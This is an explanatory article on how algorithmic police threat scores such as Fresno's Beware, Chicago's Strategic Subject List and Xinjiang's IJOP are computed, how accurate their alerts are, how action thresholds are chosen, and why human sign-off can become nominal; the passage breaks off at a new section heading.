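# Authorising police action on algorithmic threat scores: how the scores work and why human sign-off can fail

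## What a police threat score is and who acts on it

A police threat score is a software-generated rating of how much danger or criminality police should expect from a person, vehicle or address. Forces use these ratings to decide whom to watch, which cars to stop and how many officers to send to an address. A rating can be a number, a colour or a rank. The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that Avon and Somerset Police, a force in the west of England, gave every known offender in its area, around 250,000 people, a score from 1 to 100. Beware, an American product, marked addresses green, yellow or red for officers on their way to a call. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that a senior Avon and Somerset officer spoke of a "league table" of the area's most dangerous criminals. The term "threat index" covers all of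 these ratings, and "risk engine" means the software that gathers the records, computes the index and issues alerts or recommendations.

Police forces and councils that use these tools tend to say that a human makes the decision. That person sometimes catches the tool's mistakes and sometimes only signs off on its output, and the paperwork looks the same in both cases.

### From the records to the door

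In an invented example, a man who was convicted of assault ten years ago lives in a flat, and his neighbours have twice called the police about shouting.

1. Officers and call-takers write up the conviction and the two calls. They saw the events, or spoke to someone who did.
2. Overnight the risk engine combines those entries with whatever else the force holds on him and gives him 84 out of 100. Nobody reads the records at this step.
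3. The force has set 80 as its action threshold, the score at or above which an alert, a recommendation or a police response follows. His name appears on an analyst's screen.
4. The analyst can open the records, if the software links to them and there is time. The supervisor who approves a visit sees the score and the analyst's two-line summary. Her recorded approval is the sign-off.
5. A dispatcher reads out a name, an address and the words "high risk of violence". The dispatcher has seen no records at all.
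6. Two officers go to the flat expecting a violent man. Their visit is a tactical action, a term that takes in any physical police intervention: a stop, a search, an arrest, a raid, an armed response.

The neighbours may have been complaining about a loud television. Someone at step four could have found that out by opening the call logs. This is verification, which means checking whether the underlying evidence supports what the score implies. Corroboration is evidence from a source that does not depend on the machine's output, such as a housing officer who has met the man, so agreement from a second officer who has read the same score of 84 does not count.

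Systems differ widely in how far the raw evidence is passed along the chain from the software to the person who acts. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), software compares the faces of people walking through a station with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. When it finds a likely match, it shows both pictures to the operator or to the officer who may approach the person, so whoever acts can look at the evidence first. This is the written rule for a pilot that began in February 2026, and it cannot determine how carefully officers compare two faces on a crowded concourse.

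*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) recounts the testimony of an officer from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, in an Oregon case about a raid. The raid had started from a lead in ELITE, a Palantir tool that maps possible deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. The officer did not know what data lay behind the recommendation. Texas deputies who stop cars on tips from the US Border Patrol can be in a similar position. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) found that federal agents watch the plate-camera data and the deputy gets a message in a group chat.

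### Places, people and what the number measures

Predictive policing covers more than threat scoring. A 2013 guide from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sorted predictive policing methods into four kinds: predicting where and when crimes will happen, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a past crime. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) explains that in practice two families grew out of this, one forecasting places and the other forecasting individuals. Place forecasts do not accuse any particular person. They extend hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to the few locations where crime clusters and has some of the strongest evidence in criminology behind it.

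The scores covered here are those on people, vehicles and addresses, which point to particular people. An address score concerns whoever lives at that address. ELITE is hard to classify because it starts from individual addresses, some of which come from the federal health department, but ICE uses it to find areas where many people it might detain could be living, according to 404 Media's *Elite the Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid*.

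The numbers in these systems also measure different things. Avon and Somerset's offender score estimates whether a person will offend again. A facial recognition similarity score measures how alike two pictures are, and ELITE's confidence score estimates how likely a person is to be at an address. Only the offender score is strictly a threat index. The other two are evidence that may contribute to one, but even a near-perfect facial match doesn't show that the person is dangerous. This distinction is easy to lose by the time officers hear a number over the radio.

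### How often an alert is right

A school nurse checks 1,000 pupils for head lice with a quick comb test. Ten pupils have lice, so the base rate, the share of the people checked who have the trait being tested for, is 1%. The test finds eight of the ten, and the other two are missed cases. It also wrongly flags 40 of the 990 pupils who have no lice, and these are false alerts. Eight of the 48 flagged pupils have lice, so the test's precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 17%.

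Precision is low because so few pupils have lice, not because the comb is faulty. If 100 pupils had lice instead of ten, the same test would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 36 pupils without lice, and precision would rise to roughly 69%. When a condition is rare, even a fairly good test produces mostly false alerts, and the people police most want to find are rare in almost any crowd.

In early trials of live facial recognition, London's Metropolitan Police added photos of their own staff to the database to test the system. They estimated that the cameras would pick out 70% of wanted people and raise a false alert for only one passer-by in 1,000, BBC News' *Met Police to deploy facial recognition cameras* reported. Yet independent reviewers of six of the deployments could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct. Those figures are old and the software has changed, but even a low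 false alert rate can produce many false alerts in a large crowd. British Transport Police still expect a rate of 0.1% or less in most settings. At a station where 20,000 people pass the camera, that allows up to 20 false alerts, which could easily outnumber the wanted people passing through that day.

Missed cases matter as much, but they get less attention. Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) reports that the force's "Offender" model has a precision of about 0.76 and a recall, the share of real cases that the model catches, of about 0.34. This means that about 76 of every 100 people the model flags go on to reoffend, as the force counts it, but the model misses about 66 of every 100 people who reoffend. The absence of a flag is therefore much less informative than a flag, and an officer who relaxes at a door because the model hasn't flagged the person is misreading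 the tool.

The force also reported 99% accuracy for the same model, which is weak evidence that it works. Accuracy counts everyone the software correctly did not flag, so where few people reoffend, a program that flagged no one would also score well. The release also gives 0.71 for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four kinds of right and wrong answer in a single measure. On any one test, this coefficient cannot exceed the square root of precision times recall, which is about 0.51 here. The published numbers therefore cannot all describe the same test and are best treated as rough.

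### Where the human stands

Forces can place a person in the chain in three ways, and "human in the loop" gets used loosely for all of them.

The software may trigger the police response itself. Some traffic enforcement comes close to this. A trade column, The Trucker's *What do AI traffic cameras and privacy have to do with trucking*, describes roadside cameras whose software judges that a driver is distracted or not wearing a seat belt and sends pictures to officers parked up the road, too quickly for anyone to review them before they arrive. The response is still not fully automatic, because the officers receive the pictures and can decide not to pull out.

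A human may have to approve police action. British Transport Police's policy, for example, requires two separate approvals. A superintendent or more senior officer (an inspector, if the matter is urgent) authorises the deployment after considering whether it is lawful, necessary and proportionate, but this does not authorise stopping anyone. An "engagement officer" on the ground makes the final decision whether to respond to each alert. An alert alone does not justify arrest, search or detention, and the officer should first carry out further checks, unless the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that action cannot wait. However, officers are "generally expected to engage" where their review and risk assessment support it.

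The same policy requires the force to calculate the false alert rate twice, once on the software's raw output and once after the operator has dismissed alerts that looked wrong. The difference between the two rates shows how many false alerts the operator removed, but not how many wanted people the operator let go by mistake.

Finally, the software may act unless a human cancels. Suppose an alert appears on a supervisor's screen with a 30-second countdown, and a patrol car sets off when it reaches zero. The organisation chart still shows a named supervisor above the software, but if that supervisor is busy, unsure or out of the room, the car sets off anyway, whereas it would have waited if approval were required. British Transport Police let the officer in tactical command suspend or end a deployment at any time, but in addition to the required approvals.

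A police force's practice can differ from its written procedures. Approvers who cannot see the evidence, or have no time to look at it, cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. This is nominal sign-off, and its results are much the same as if the system dispatched officers without human approval.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Several of the best-known systems for listing dangerous or endangered people are no longer used. Chicago's police retired their ranking of people they thought likely to shoot or be shot. By June 2023, Bristol City Council had stopped using two models, built with Avon and Somerset Police, that scored children for risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. Wilding and Burgess report that staff had described the models as "not fit for operational use". The models may have wrongly flagged some people and missed children at real risk, according to The Bristol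 Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026). However, Avon and Somerset's offender model was still running at the force's latest audit.

Other kinds of scoring have spread. After a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police planned to have fixed facial recognition cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, Computer Weekly reported. *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) describes how Flock, which runs a nationwide network of plate cameras in the United States, began offering to flag "suspicious" patterns of movement. The Border Patrol flags drivers based on their travel and finances, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*. But at least 30 American cities have ended or cancelled plate-reader contracts since early 2025,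 according to an NPR figure cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

### The case for scoring, and the worry

Police have more body camera footage, jail calls, plate camera records and case files than they can review, and the relevant fact may be in another agency's database. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who led the Bristol project, gave Wilding and Burgess an example. A school knows that a child's absences are rising, and the police know that the same child has just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time. Together, these facts might bring in social services when neither would alone.

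Speed and officer safety are also arguments for using scores. A wanted man crossing a station concourse is gone in a minute. Officers walking up to a door would like to know whether the person behind it has attacked police before, and a timely warning may decide whether they knock or wait for colleagues. R Street Institute points out that crime is concentrated among a small share of people, so looking harder at some people than at others is reasonable in itself. The alternative to a score is often a hunch. A former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the plate software was a more sophisticated version of what agents had always done by experience. A hunch leaves nothing to audit, whereas Avon and Somerset's software produced precision figures that outsiders can criticise.

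These are serious arguments, but the Bristol evidence supports only part of them. Social Finance, a nonprofit that reviewed the project in 2023, found the joined-up database useful to child protection staff but called the risk scores its "weakest element". Davies himself said that most of the output "told you what you already knew". After the police stopped feeding council data into the models, the scores got so much worse that recent victims of sexual offences scored below burglars. The benefit came from having the records in one place, where a social worker could read them. In London the benefit is hard to establish for a different reason. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that nobody can prove the Metropolitan Police's claim of a greater impact on public safety without knowing the full cost of deployments, and she wants the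 force to stop using the technology at once.

Critics worry most that police will start with an answer and work backwards to see whether it is accurate. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, gave this warning in a report by the news outlet Stateline, which The Spokesman-Review carried. Working backwards can succeed if someone checks the answer, but otherwise whoever the software picked suffers the consequences. In September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, arrived at an innocent couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn because a Flock camera had misidentified their truck as one from a road-rage incident. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American public-interest law firm, includes the case in its list of plate-reader errors.

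Even people who set out to check may not keep it up. One worker told the Social Finance reviewers about methodically going through the 30 names on the list, emailing people and checking every detail, which took so much time that the worker more or less stopped. Davies says his staff neither understood nor valued the scores, so they never relied on them.

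## How a threat score is computed

Staff can only check a score if they know which records went into it and how much each one counted. Most risk engines turn each record into a number and combine the numbers with a formula. An input's weight is how much it counts in that formula. Fresno in California, Chicago, and the Chinese region of Xinjiang each ran a system that is at least partly documented, and the three systems differ at nearly every step.

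### Beware: a colour during an emergency call

Fresno's police opened a Real Time Crime Center in July 2015. Bedoian's *Fresno Police Introduce New Surveillance Technology* describes two officers at computer consoles, facing a wall of 55 screens. One of their tools was Beware, made by Intrado, which supplies technology for emergency calls.

*The new way police are surveilling you* (The Cullman Times, 2016, reprinted from the Washington Post) reported that Intrado's Beware software automatically searched an address while patrol officers drove to a call. It returned the residents' names and searched for each of them in sources including arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media posts. According to ABC30's *Fresno police scanning social media to assess threat*, Intrado bought billions of items of personal data, the same material that credit agencies hold, and added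 arrest records from police databases. The software computed a numerical threat score for each person and converted it into green, yellow or red, all within seconds.

Beware held data on close to 100% of the city's adults and residential addresses and added new court records every day, according to the City of Fresno's *Actions pertaining to the award of a sole source service contract* (2016). Residents could get a score without calling the police or living where the trouble was. Stanley (2016), in *Eight Problems With Police "Threat Scores"*, quotes an Intrado brochure about "Beware Nearby", a product that scored the addresses surrounding a given location.

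Intrado treated the weights as a trade secret, so the Fresno police could not tell how much a misdemeanour counted relative to a felony, or how much either counted relative to a threatening comment on Facebook. The Washington Times (2016) noted that their chief, Jerry Dyer, told a local television station in November 2015 that he did not know whether Beware examined people's social media connections. Two months later, the Post reported that it did. According to The Week's *Police have apps to scan your social media*, a vice-president of Intrado told Reuters that online comments that "could be construed as offensive" affected the rating. At a council hearing in November 2015, one member cited a local report that a woman's threat level had gone up because she was tweeting about a card game called Rage, but nobody in the room could find out whether that was true.

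Another council member, Clinton Olivier, asked Dyer at the hearing to look up Olivier's own threat level. Olivier was rated green but his home was rated yellow, which a police official said might be because of someone who had lived there before. Olivier complained that his green rating would not help him, because officers would treat whoever came out of the house "in his boxer shorts as the yellow guy". Hess (2016), in *Fresno PD Drops Color-Coded Threat Assessments*, wrote that the software had labelled Olivier himself yellow. But he was green and his house yellow in both the Post's account, which is more detailed, and that of SC Magazine, which interviewed him.

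It is less clear whether those officers would have known about the yellow. Dyer said that officers on the street never saw the scores, that no score triggered a particular response, and that operators used the colours as a prompt to look further into someone's background. The first claim has no support beyond his word. Press accounts that "officers" received the colours do not necessarily contradict him, since the people at the consoles were officers too. The Week's item says that officers could use Beware themselves, but it describes the product in general, not Fresno's arrangement. Staff in the crime centre probably saw the colour and chose what to pass on to patrol officers. Government Technology's *Fresno Council Halts Purchase of Data Software Wanted by Police* reports that dispatchers could relay what Beware found by radio or to the computer in the patrol car.

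That arrangement protects residents less than Dyer implied. Nextgov's *How Police Departments Can Evaluate Threats by Using an Algorithm* points out that an error by Beware would still reach officers, but second hand. The patrol officer would hear a warning from a colleague and have no way of knowing that it came from a colour rating based on a former tenant.

The police could point to a success in which Beware gave a red rating to a man who was threatening his ex-girlfriend. The records behind the rating showed a firearm conviction and gang associations. The police called a negotiator, and the man, who turned out to have a gun, surrendered. The firearm conviction was good reason for caution, but an ordinary search of his criminal record would have found it without a score.

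Fresno soon tested this unintentionally when, after the hearing, the police had Intrado remove the colours, the scores and the social media posts, and put an asterisk beside the name of anyone with a criminal history. Sergeant Steve Casto, who ran the crime centre, told Hess that the colours were not worth fighting for: "We didn't get that kind of value from that piece." In March 2016, weeks after the colours were turned off, relatives called from a house where a woman had been stabbed to death. ABC30 reported that officers had the suspect's car and mobile number from Beware within seconds. Dyer said that collecting the same information by hand would take an hour. As with the shared database in Bristol, the benefit came from getting the records quickly in one place, and it remained after the score was removed.

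The council voted 5–0 on 31 March 2016 against a five-year contract for Beware, even though the contract would have ended at once if anyone switched the scoring back on. Booker T. Lewis, one of the pastors who opposed it, told the council that residents needed to understand the algorithms and variables behind Beware. He had some reason for distrust, because Hess had reported in January that the reduced version searched only internal databases, but the city's contract papers in March still described thousands of public and commercial sources. The police tried again that December with the version that had no scores. Under the proposal in City of Fresno's *Award a sole source service contract in the amount of $132,000* (2016), only vetted crime centre staff could have used Beware, and the system would have logged every use. The council postponed its decision.

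### A score with four inputs

Beware's formula is secret, so this example uses an invented one to show how an old record can change a colour rating. Suppose a risk engine adds up points from four inputs. A total below 30 is green, 30 to 59 is yellow, and 60 or more is red. The engine scores two people who live at different addresses.

| Input | Points | Woman, as the records stand | Woman, after correction | Man |
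|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own conviction for violence in the past ten years | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Police calls to the address in the past two years | 5 each, up to 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Weapons conviction of anyone listed at the address | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Social media post containing a listed word | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **50** | **20** | **50** |
| **Colour** | | **Yellow** | **Green** | **Yellow** |

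The woman has no convictions. Police came to her flat twice, once about noise and once because her son was late home from school, and she posts about boxing. Thirty of her 50 points come from a weapons conviction of the previous tenant, who moved out three years ago but is still listed at the flat in a commercial database. If someone deletes that entry, her score drops to 20 and her rating changes from yellow to green.

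The man is also rated yellow with 50 points, but half of his total comes from his own violent conviction. An officer about to knock on either door would want to know where the points came from, and neither the colour nor the total shows this. A breakdown under the colour would show the operator that 30 of the woman's 50 points came from one record, and that the name on that record doesn't match the name on the lease. This check takes about a minute, if the screen allows it.

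The larger a record's weight, the more harm a mistake in it can do. In this formula a weapons record is worth 30 points and the green and yellow bands are each 30 points wide, so a mistaken weapons record always moves a person who is not already red up exactly one colour. Such a mistake would put the man at 80, which is red. If the same record were worth five points, the woman would score 25 and stay green, even with the old tenant still listed in the database. When a company keeps its weights secret, the police cannot explain a score or tell which of the hundreds of records behind it are worth checking first.

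Errors of this kind are common in the data such software uses. Stanley notes that the US Federal Trade Commission found few provisions about accuracy in data brokers' contracts, and that credit reports often confuse people with similar names. According to Nextgov's commentary, outdated address records would affect poorer people more, because they tend to live in flats with a high turnover, where past tenants' records would pile up much more than at family houses. The commentary adds that if social media posts count for enough, someone with a grudge could raise another person's score by opening a few fake accounts.

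### Chicago's list: a standing score on everyone arrested

Chicago's Strategic Subject List held a score for each person on file, which police could look up at any time, without an emergency call. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions from 2012 onwards, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The formula changed so much that the early and late versions made different predictions.

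*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the version that police piloted in 2013, which had two inputs. A first-degree link meant that police had once arrested the person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. A second-degree link meant that the person had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The model counted both kinds of link over the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. It then fitted a quadratic curve, which made each further link add more risk than the one before.

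The score expressed a person's risk of being a homicide victim as a multiple of the general public's risk. For people with many links, the curve produced multiples in the thousands, probably more because of its shape than because of anything known about those people. The modellers capped the figure at "500+". Neither input recorded any violence by the person being scored.

Each police district was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and everyone who scored 500 or more, but a central operations unit first reviewed the names and changed some based on its own intelligence. The 426 people on the police list of 26 March 2013 were therefore not simply the 426 highest scorers.

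By the last two versions the model was trying to predict whether someone would be a "party to violence", either the victim or the offender in a shooting, over the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), a review by the city's watchdog, lists the inputs:

- times the person had been shot
- times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
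- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- arrests for violent incidents
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling
- narcotics arrests and gang affiliation, in version 5 only

The police launched version 6 in January 2019 as the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. It dropped the last two and sorted people into tiers instead of giving them scores.

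Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. A single arrest for a non-violent misdemeanour, such as some cases of speeding, was enough. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the department gave an identifying number only to people it had arrested and fingerprinted. The programme therefore left out many past shooting victims, although it was meant partly to find future ones and used being shot as an input.

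An arrest still raised a person's score after prosecutors dropped the case or a jury acquitted them. The police used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", warnings that came with an offer of social services. Under the department's orders, anyone who had received one could face harsher charges if arrested again. The Inspector General concluded that the system may in effect have punished people for acts they had not been convicted of.

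One argument for counting arrests that haven't led to convictions is that courts are slow. A model that used only convictions would miss the months in which a shooting and its reprisals happen. An arrest may also predict that the person arrested will be shot, whether or not they were guilty. The Inspector General took no position on whether arrests alone predict violence, but recommended counting an arrest differently depending on whether it led to a charge or a conviction. This would allow quick scoring without treating every arrest as proof of guilt.

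The Chicago police also did not update any of their scores between August 2016 and January 2019. In that period, someone with a high score kept it even if they had since stayed out of trouble, and someone first arrested in 2017 had no score. The Inspector General also found smaller faults. Some entries lacked the person's age at latest arrest, which strongly affected the score. Some people had criminal activity recorded after the date of their death, and some had more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten, which is impossible. These errors affected only a small percentage of the people scored, but nobody could tell from looking at a score whether it was affected.

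### What happened to the 426 people on the pilot list

Saunders and colleagues at RAND tested whether being on the 2013 list affected the people on it. The police refused to choose names at random, which would have allowed the cleanest test, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people who were not on the list but also had at least one link to a homicide victim. For each of them, they estimated the probability, *p*, that someone with that record would have been listed, and weighted the person by *p*/(1 − *p*). A person with an even chance of being listed counted fully, while a person with a one in ten chance counted for about a ninth. After weighting, the pool was statistically equivalent to about 273 people. Those on the list still had somewhat higher average risk scores (269 against 209), and the researchers adjusted for that in a second step.

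A year later, the people on the list were no more or less likely to have been shot or killed than the comparison group. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list was introduced. But when the researchers reran the analysis as if the list had started in one of the preceding months, they found a fall at least as large, so the decline had begun before the list did.

The list, which was meant to identify likely victims, also missed all but three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year. Those three were 0.7% of the 426 people listed, roughly double the death rate of about 0.4% in the unweighted pool. (The article also gives the pool's rate as 0.036% in one place, which does not fit its own count of 64 deaths.) Even in a group with hundreds of times the ordinary resident's risk, almost nobody was killed.

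The one clear difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This figure is uncertain because it rests on nine arrests among those listed and five in the comparison group. The published standard error implies a plausible range from about 1.2 to 6.7, and this was one of five outcomes the researchers tested.

If the effect is real, it could mean that the list made people more violent, or that it made the police more likely to arrest them. Saunders and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The police told them that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. People on the list had more contact with officers, and were about 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form on which an officer records a stop or conversation. However, the extra contact did not account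 for the extra arrests. The dates of the shootings might have shown whether they happened before or after the list existed, but only five of the nine dates were available. A third possibility is that the operations unit had listed people whom detectives already suspected, a difference that weighting by arrest records could not remove.

The study is weaker evidence against prediction itself. Districts got almost no instruction on what to do with the names, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations that the researchers watched, so even a good forecast would probably have failed. The Illinois team later claimed that 29% of the 400 highest scorers in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be far better than the pilot, but it is the developers' own figure and counts a much broader outcome than being killed. By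 the time RAND's evaluation of version 1 appeared, the police were using version 5, and the Inspector General found that neither RAND nor the police had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department shut the programme down in November 2019. As of that August, the university had still not given it the model, so it could not have run the scores on its own.

### Xinjiang: from daily life to a list of names

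The Integrated Joint Operations Platform covers Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the authorities have held large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. Police and officials use the platform through a phone app, which Human Rights Watch examined in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Cure53, a German security company, reverse-engineered the app so that the researchers could see what information it requested and what it sent back.

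The platform gathers far more than criminal records. Officials use the app to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car, religious practice and travel abroad. Checkpoints, cameras and identity-card readers record where people go, and other records show who buys petrol and how much electricity a household uses. The app flags several kinds of people for attention, including those who avoid using the front door, seldom talk to their neighbours or do not use a smartphone.

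The tasks that Human Rights Watch describes look more like a set of rules than a sum of weighted inputs, and any one rule is enough to bring an official to someone's home. The platform can send an alert to a nearby official if a phone goes off the network, a household uses too much electricity, or somebody buys petrol for a car registered to another person. The official questions the person, types in an explanation and records whether the police should investigate further. The official can see which rule set off the visit, which Fresno's colours did not show, but this does little to help the person being questioned because the rule itself treats ordinary behaviour as suspicious.

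In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published internal bulletins, as part of the *China Cables*, that show what could happen to people the platform flagged. According to one, the platform identified 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. Another bulletin told officials to investigate users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, one by one and to send anyone they could not clear for "concentrated training". The officials did not have to find evidence of a crime.

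The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the centres provided vocational education to prevent terrorism. The consortium said experts had authenticated the documents before publication. The documents describe the system as it was in 2017, and the app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from about the same time, so the platform may work differently now.

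### What the scores predicted and what police took them to mean

The passages of Intrado's brochure that Stanley quotes mention scoring commercial records and "potential threats" but don't define a threat, even though Beware's red rating looked like a forecast of violence. They also name no outcome, such as an attack on an officer, that anyone could count to see whether red addresses were more dangerous than green ones. Casto objected to the term "threat assessment" and said the aim was to give officers as much information as possible on the way to a call. A yellow rating for a house in Fresno meant that something in the records of somebody connected with the house had earned points. Olivier expected officers to take it to mean that a dangerous man might open the door, and the traffic-light colours encourage that reading.

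In Xinjiang, a flag meant that someone had departed from a pattern the authorities had set. Officials treated it as a sign of extremism, and in the week the bulletin covers they sent almost two-thirds of the people flagged to the camps. Detaining people also made the flags impossible to test, because when someone in a camp commits no attack, the authorities can say the camp prevented one, and nobody can learn what the person would have done if left free.

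Chicago's police had a stated outcome for their scores to predict, but many of them misunderstood it. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and described an input that the model no longer used. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or their associates, and an intelligence officer believed all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. Several senior officers said the scores were only for choosing whom to warn and offer help, but the department's written orders also linked the scores to its campaign against gangs and to a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders.

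From March 2015 officers also wrote the scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors and other agencies could read them without guidance on what they meant. The later versions combined the risk of shooting somebody and the risk of being shot into one score, so a high score did not establish that the arrested person was dangerous, although it looked as if it did. The 2013 version was even weaker evidence of danger, because it forecast whether a person would be killed. A commander who saw "500+" beside a man's name that year and sent officers to find a likely gunman was misreading that forecast.

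## Choosing the score at which police act

Even when everyone reads the scores correctly, someone still has to choose the action threshold, the score at which police act. Lowering the threshold means police miss fewer dangerous people but act against more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

No threshold eliminates both false matches and missed matches, because some pairs of photographs of the same person score lower than some pairs of different people. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the face-matching software of the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Excluding a pair of identical twins, the highest score for photographs of two different people was 0.653. In 13 of about 4,000 searches, two photographs of the same person scored lower than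 that, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes. A threshold of 0.66 would have missed all 13, while any threshold low enough to catch them all would have wrongly matched at least one pair of different people.

### A million people and a hundred threats

Suppose a risk engine scores one million people, of whom 100 are real threats. At the chosen threshold, it flags 80% of the threats and 0.5% of everyone else. It therefore catches 80 threats and misses 20, but it also flags about 5,000 people who are not threats. Only 80 of about 5,080 alerts are correct, a precision of 1.6%, so officers would answer about 64 alerts for each real threat.

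Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers at once. The table shows the same million people at three settings, with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Threats flagged | Others flagged | True alerts | Threats missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 3% | 95 | 5 | about 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.5% | 80 | 20 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| High | 50% | 0.02% | 50 | 50 | about 200 | 20% |

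Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the middle one finds 30 more threats and adds about 4,800 false alerts. Only 0.6% of the added alerts are correct, compared with 1.6% of all alerts at the middle setting. Precision is an average over everyone above the threshold, and if the score works at all, the people just above it are the least likely of that group to be threats. A commander considering a lower threshold should therefore ask how many true and false alerts the change would add, because the new average doesn't show this.

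The base rate also matters, as it did with the head lice. Here is the middle setting again, with the same 100 threats in smaller and smaller groups.

| People scored | Real threats | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 80 | about 50 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 4 or 5 | 95% |

A tool that is hopeless for sweeping a whole city could still help detectives decide which of a thousand suspects to look at first.

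That conclusion may not hold, because harmless people on a list of suspects differ from harmless people in general. They are on the list because they have records or know someone who does, and the risk engine may flag them more often for the same reasons. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 0.5%, the list of 10,000 would produce 495 false alerts and precision would fall from 62% to 14%. A vendor's error rates from tests on the general public are therefore a poor guide to the error rates on such a list.

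### How likely is likely enough

A precision of 1.6% rules out some responses and not others. To see which, let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is a real threat. Let *B* be the harm that police avert by acting against a real threat, and *C* the harm they do by acting against someone harmless. On average, acting does more good than harm when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, so police should act when

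*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is four times *C*, the threshold probability is 1/5, or 20%. Five actions at that probability would, on average, avert one harm of size four and cause four harms of size one, so the harm averted would equal the harm caused.

Maria Lungu and Steven L. Johnson of the University of Virginia point out in Salon that systems for detecting infections often accept extra false positives to avoid missing contagious people. Medical staff then look into each case, so a false positive does little harm.

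Police responses differ enormously in *C*, so they need different bars. A records check takes an analyst a few minutes, and the person may never know about it. If the harm averted is 200 times the harm of a pointless check, the bar is about 0.5%, and the middle setting in the example is good enough. A street stop costs an innocent person time, embarrassment and perhaps a search in front of neighbours. If *B* is four times *C*, the bar is 20%, and a middle-setting alert alone does not justify a stop. In an armed entry, a mistake can kill the people inside or the officers. If *C* is four times *B*, the bar is 80%, and none of the three settings comes near it.

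*B* is the harm an armed entry averts compared with the next best option, so it can be small even when the entry might save a life. If officers could instead watch the house until the man comes out, *B* includes only the harm he would have done in the meantime. When he is holding a hostage, that harm is large, and the score needed to justify entry is lower.

Using one threshold for every police response causes problems because an alert that easily justifies a second look at an image can be too weak to justify an armed response. Lungu and Johnson describe a case from October 2025, when an AI camera outside a Baltimore high school mistook a bag of crisps in 17-year-old Taki Allen's pocket for a gun. Officers drew their weapons, forced him to his knees and handcuffed him.

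The rule requires a probability, and most scores are not probabilities. A face-match score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the match is right, nor does a score of 84 out of 100 from an offender model mean an 84% chance that the prediction is right. To turn a score into a probability, someone has to check past cases to find how often matches or predictions with that score were right.

The rule can also justify almost anything if *B* is large enough. Suppose police fear a bombing and put *B* at 10,000 times *C*. The bar falls to just under the 0.01% base rate in the million-person example, so under the rule police should stop all one million people without scoring anyone. Most people would reject that conclusion because they think a person has a right to be left alone unless there is reason to suspect that person in particular. The law similarly sets minimum grounds for a stop or search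 that no estimate of *B* can lower.

The rule also leaves out how harms and benefits are distributed. The people police wrongly stop bear *C*, while *B* goes to possible victims elsewhere. Everyone might accept a small risk in exchange for safety if errors were spread evenly, but errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. In Mansfield's tests, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could not isolate a reason. Such a person could be stopped at every camera in the city even if the average false alert rate were very low.

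Some critics say the harm begins when people are scanned, before any alert. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British privacy group, called it alarming that police cameras had scanned more than three million people in London in a year, and described the technology as mass surveillance. A value of *C* that covers only wrongful stops leaves out any harm from the scanning itself.

### Adding evidence without counting it twice

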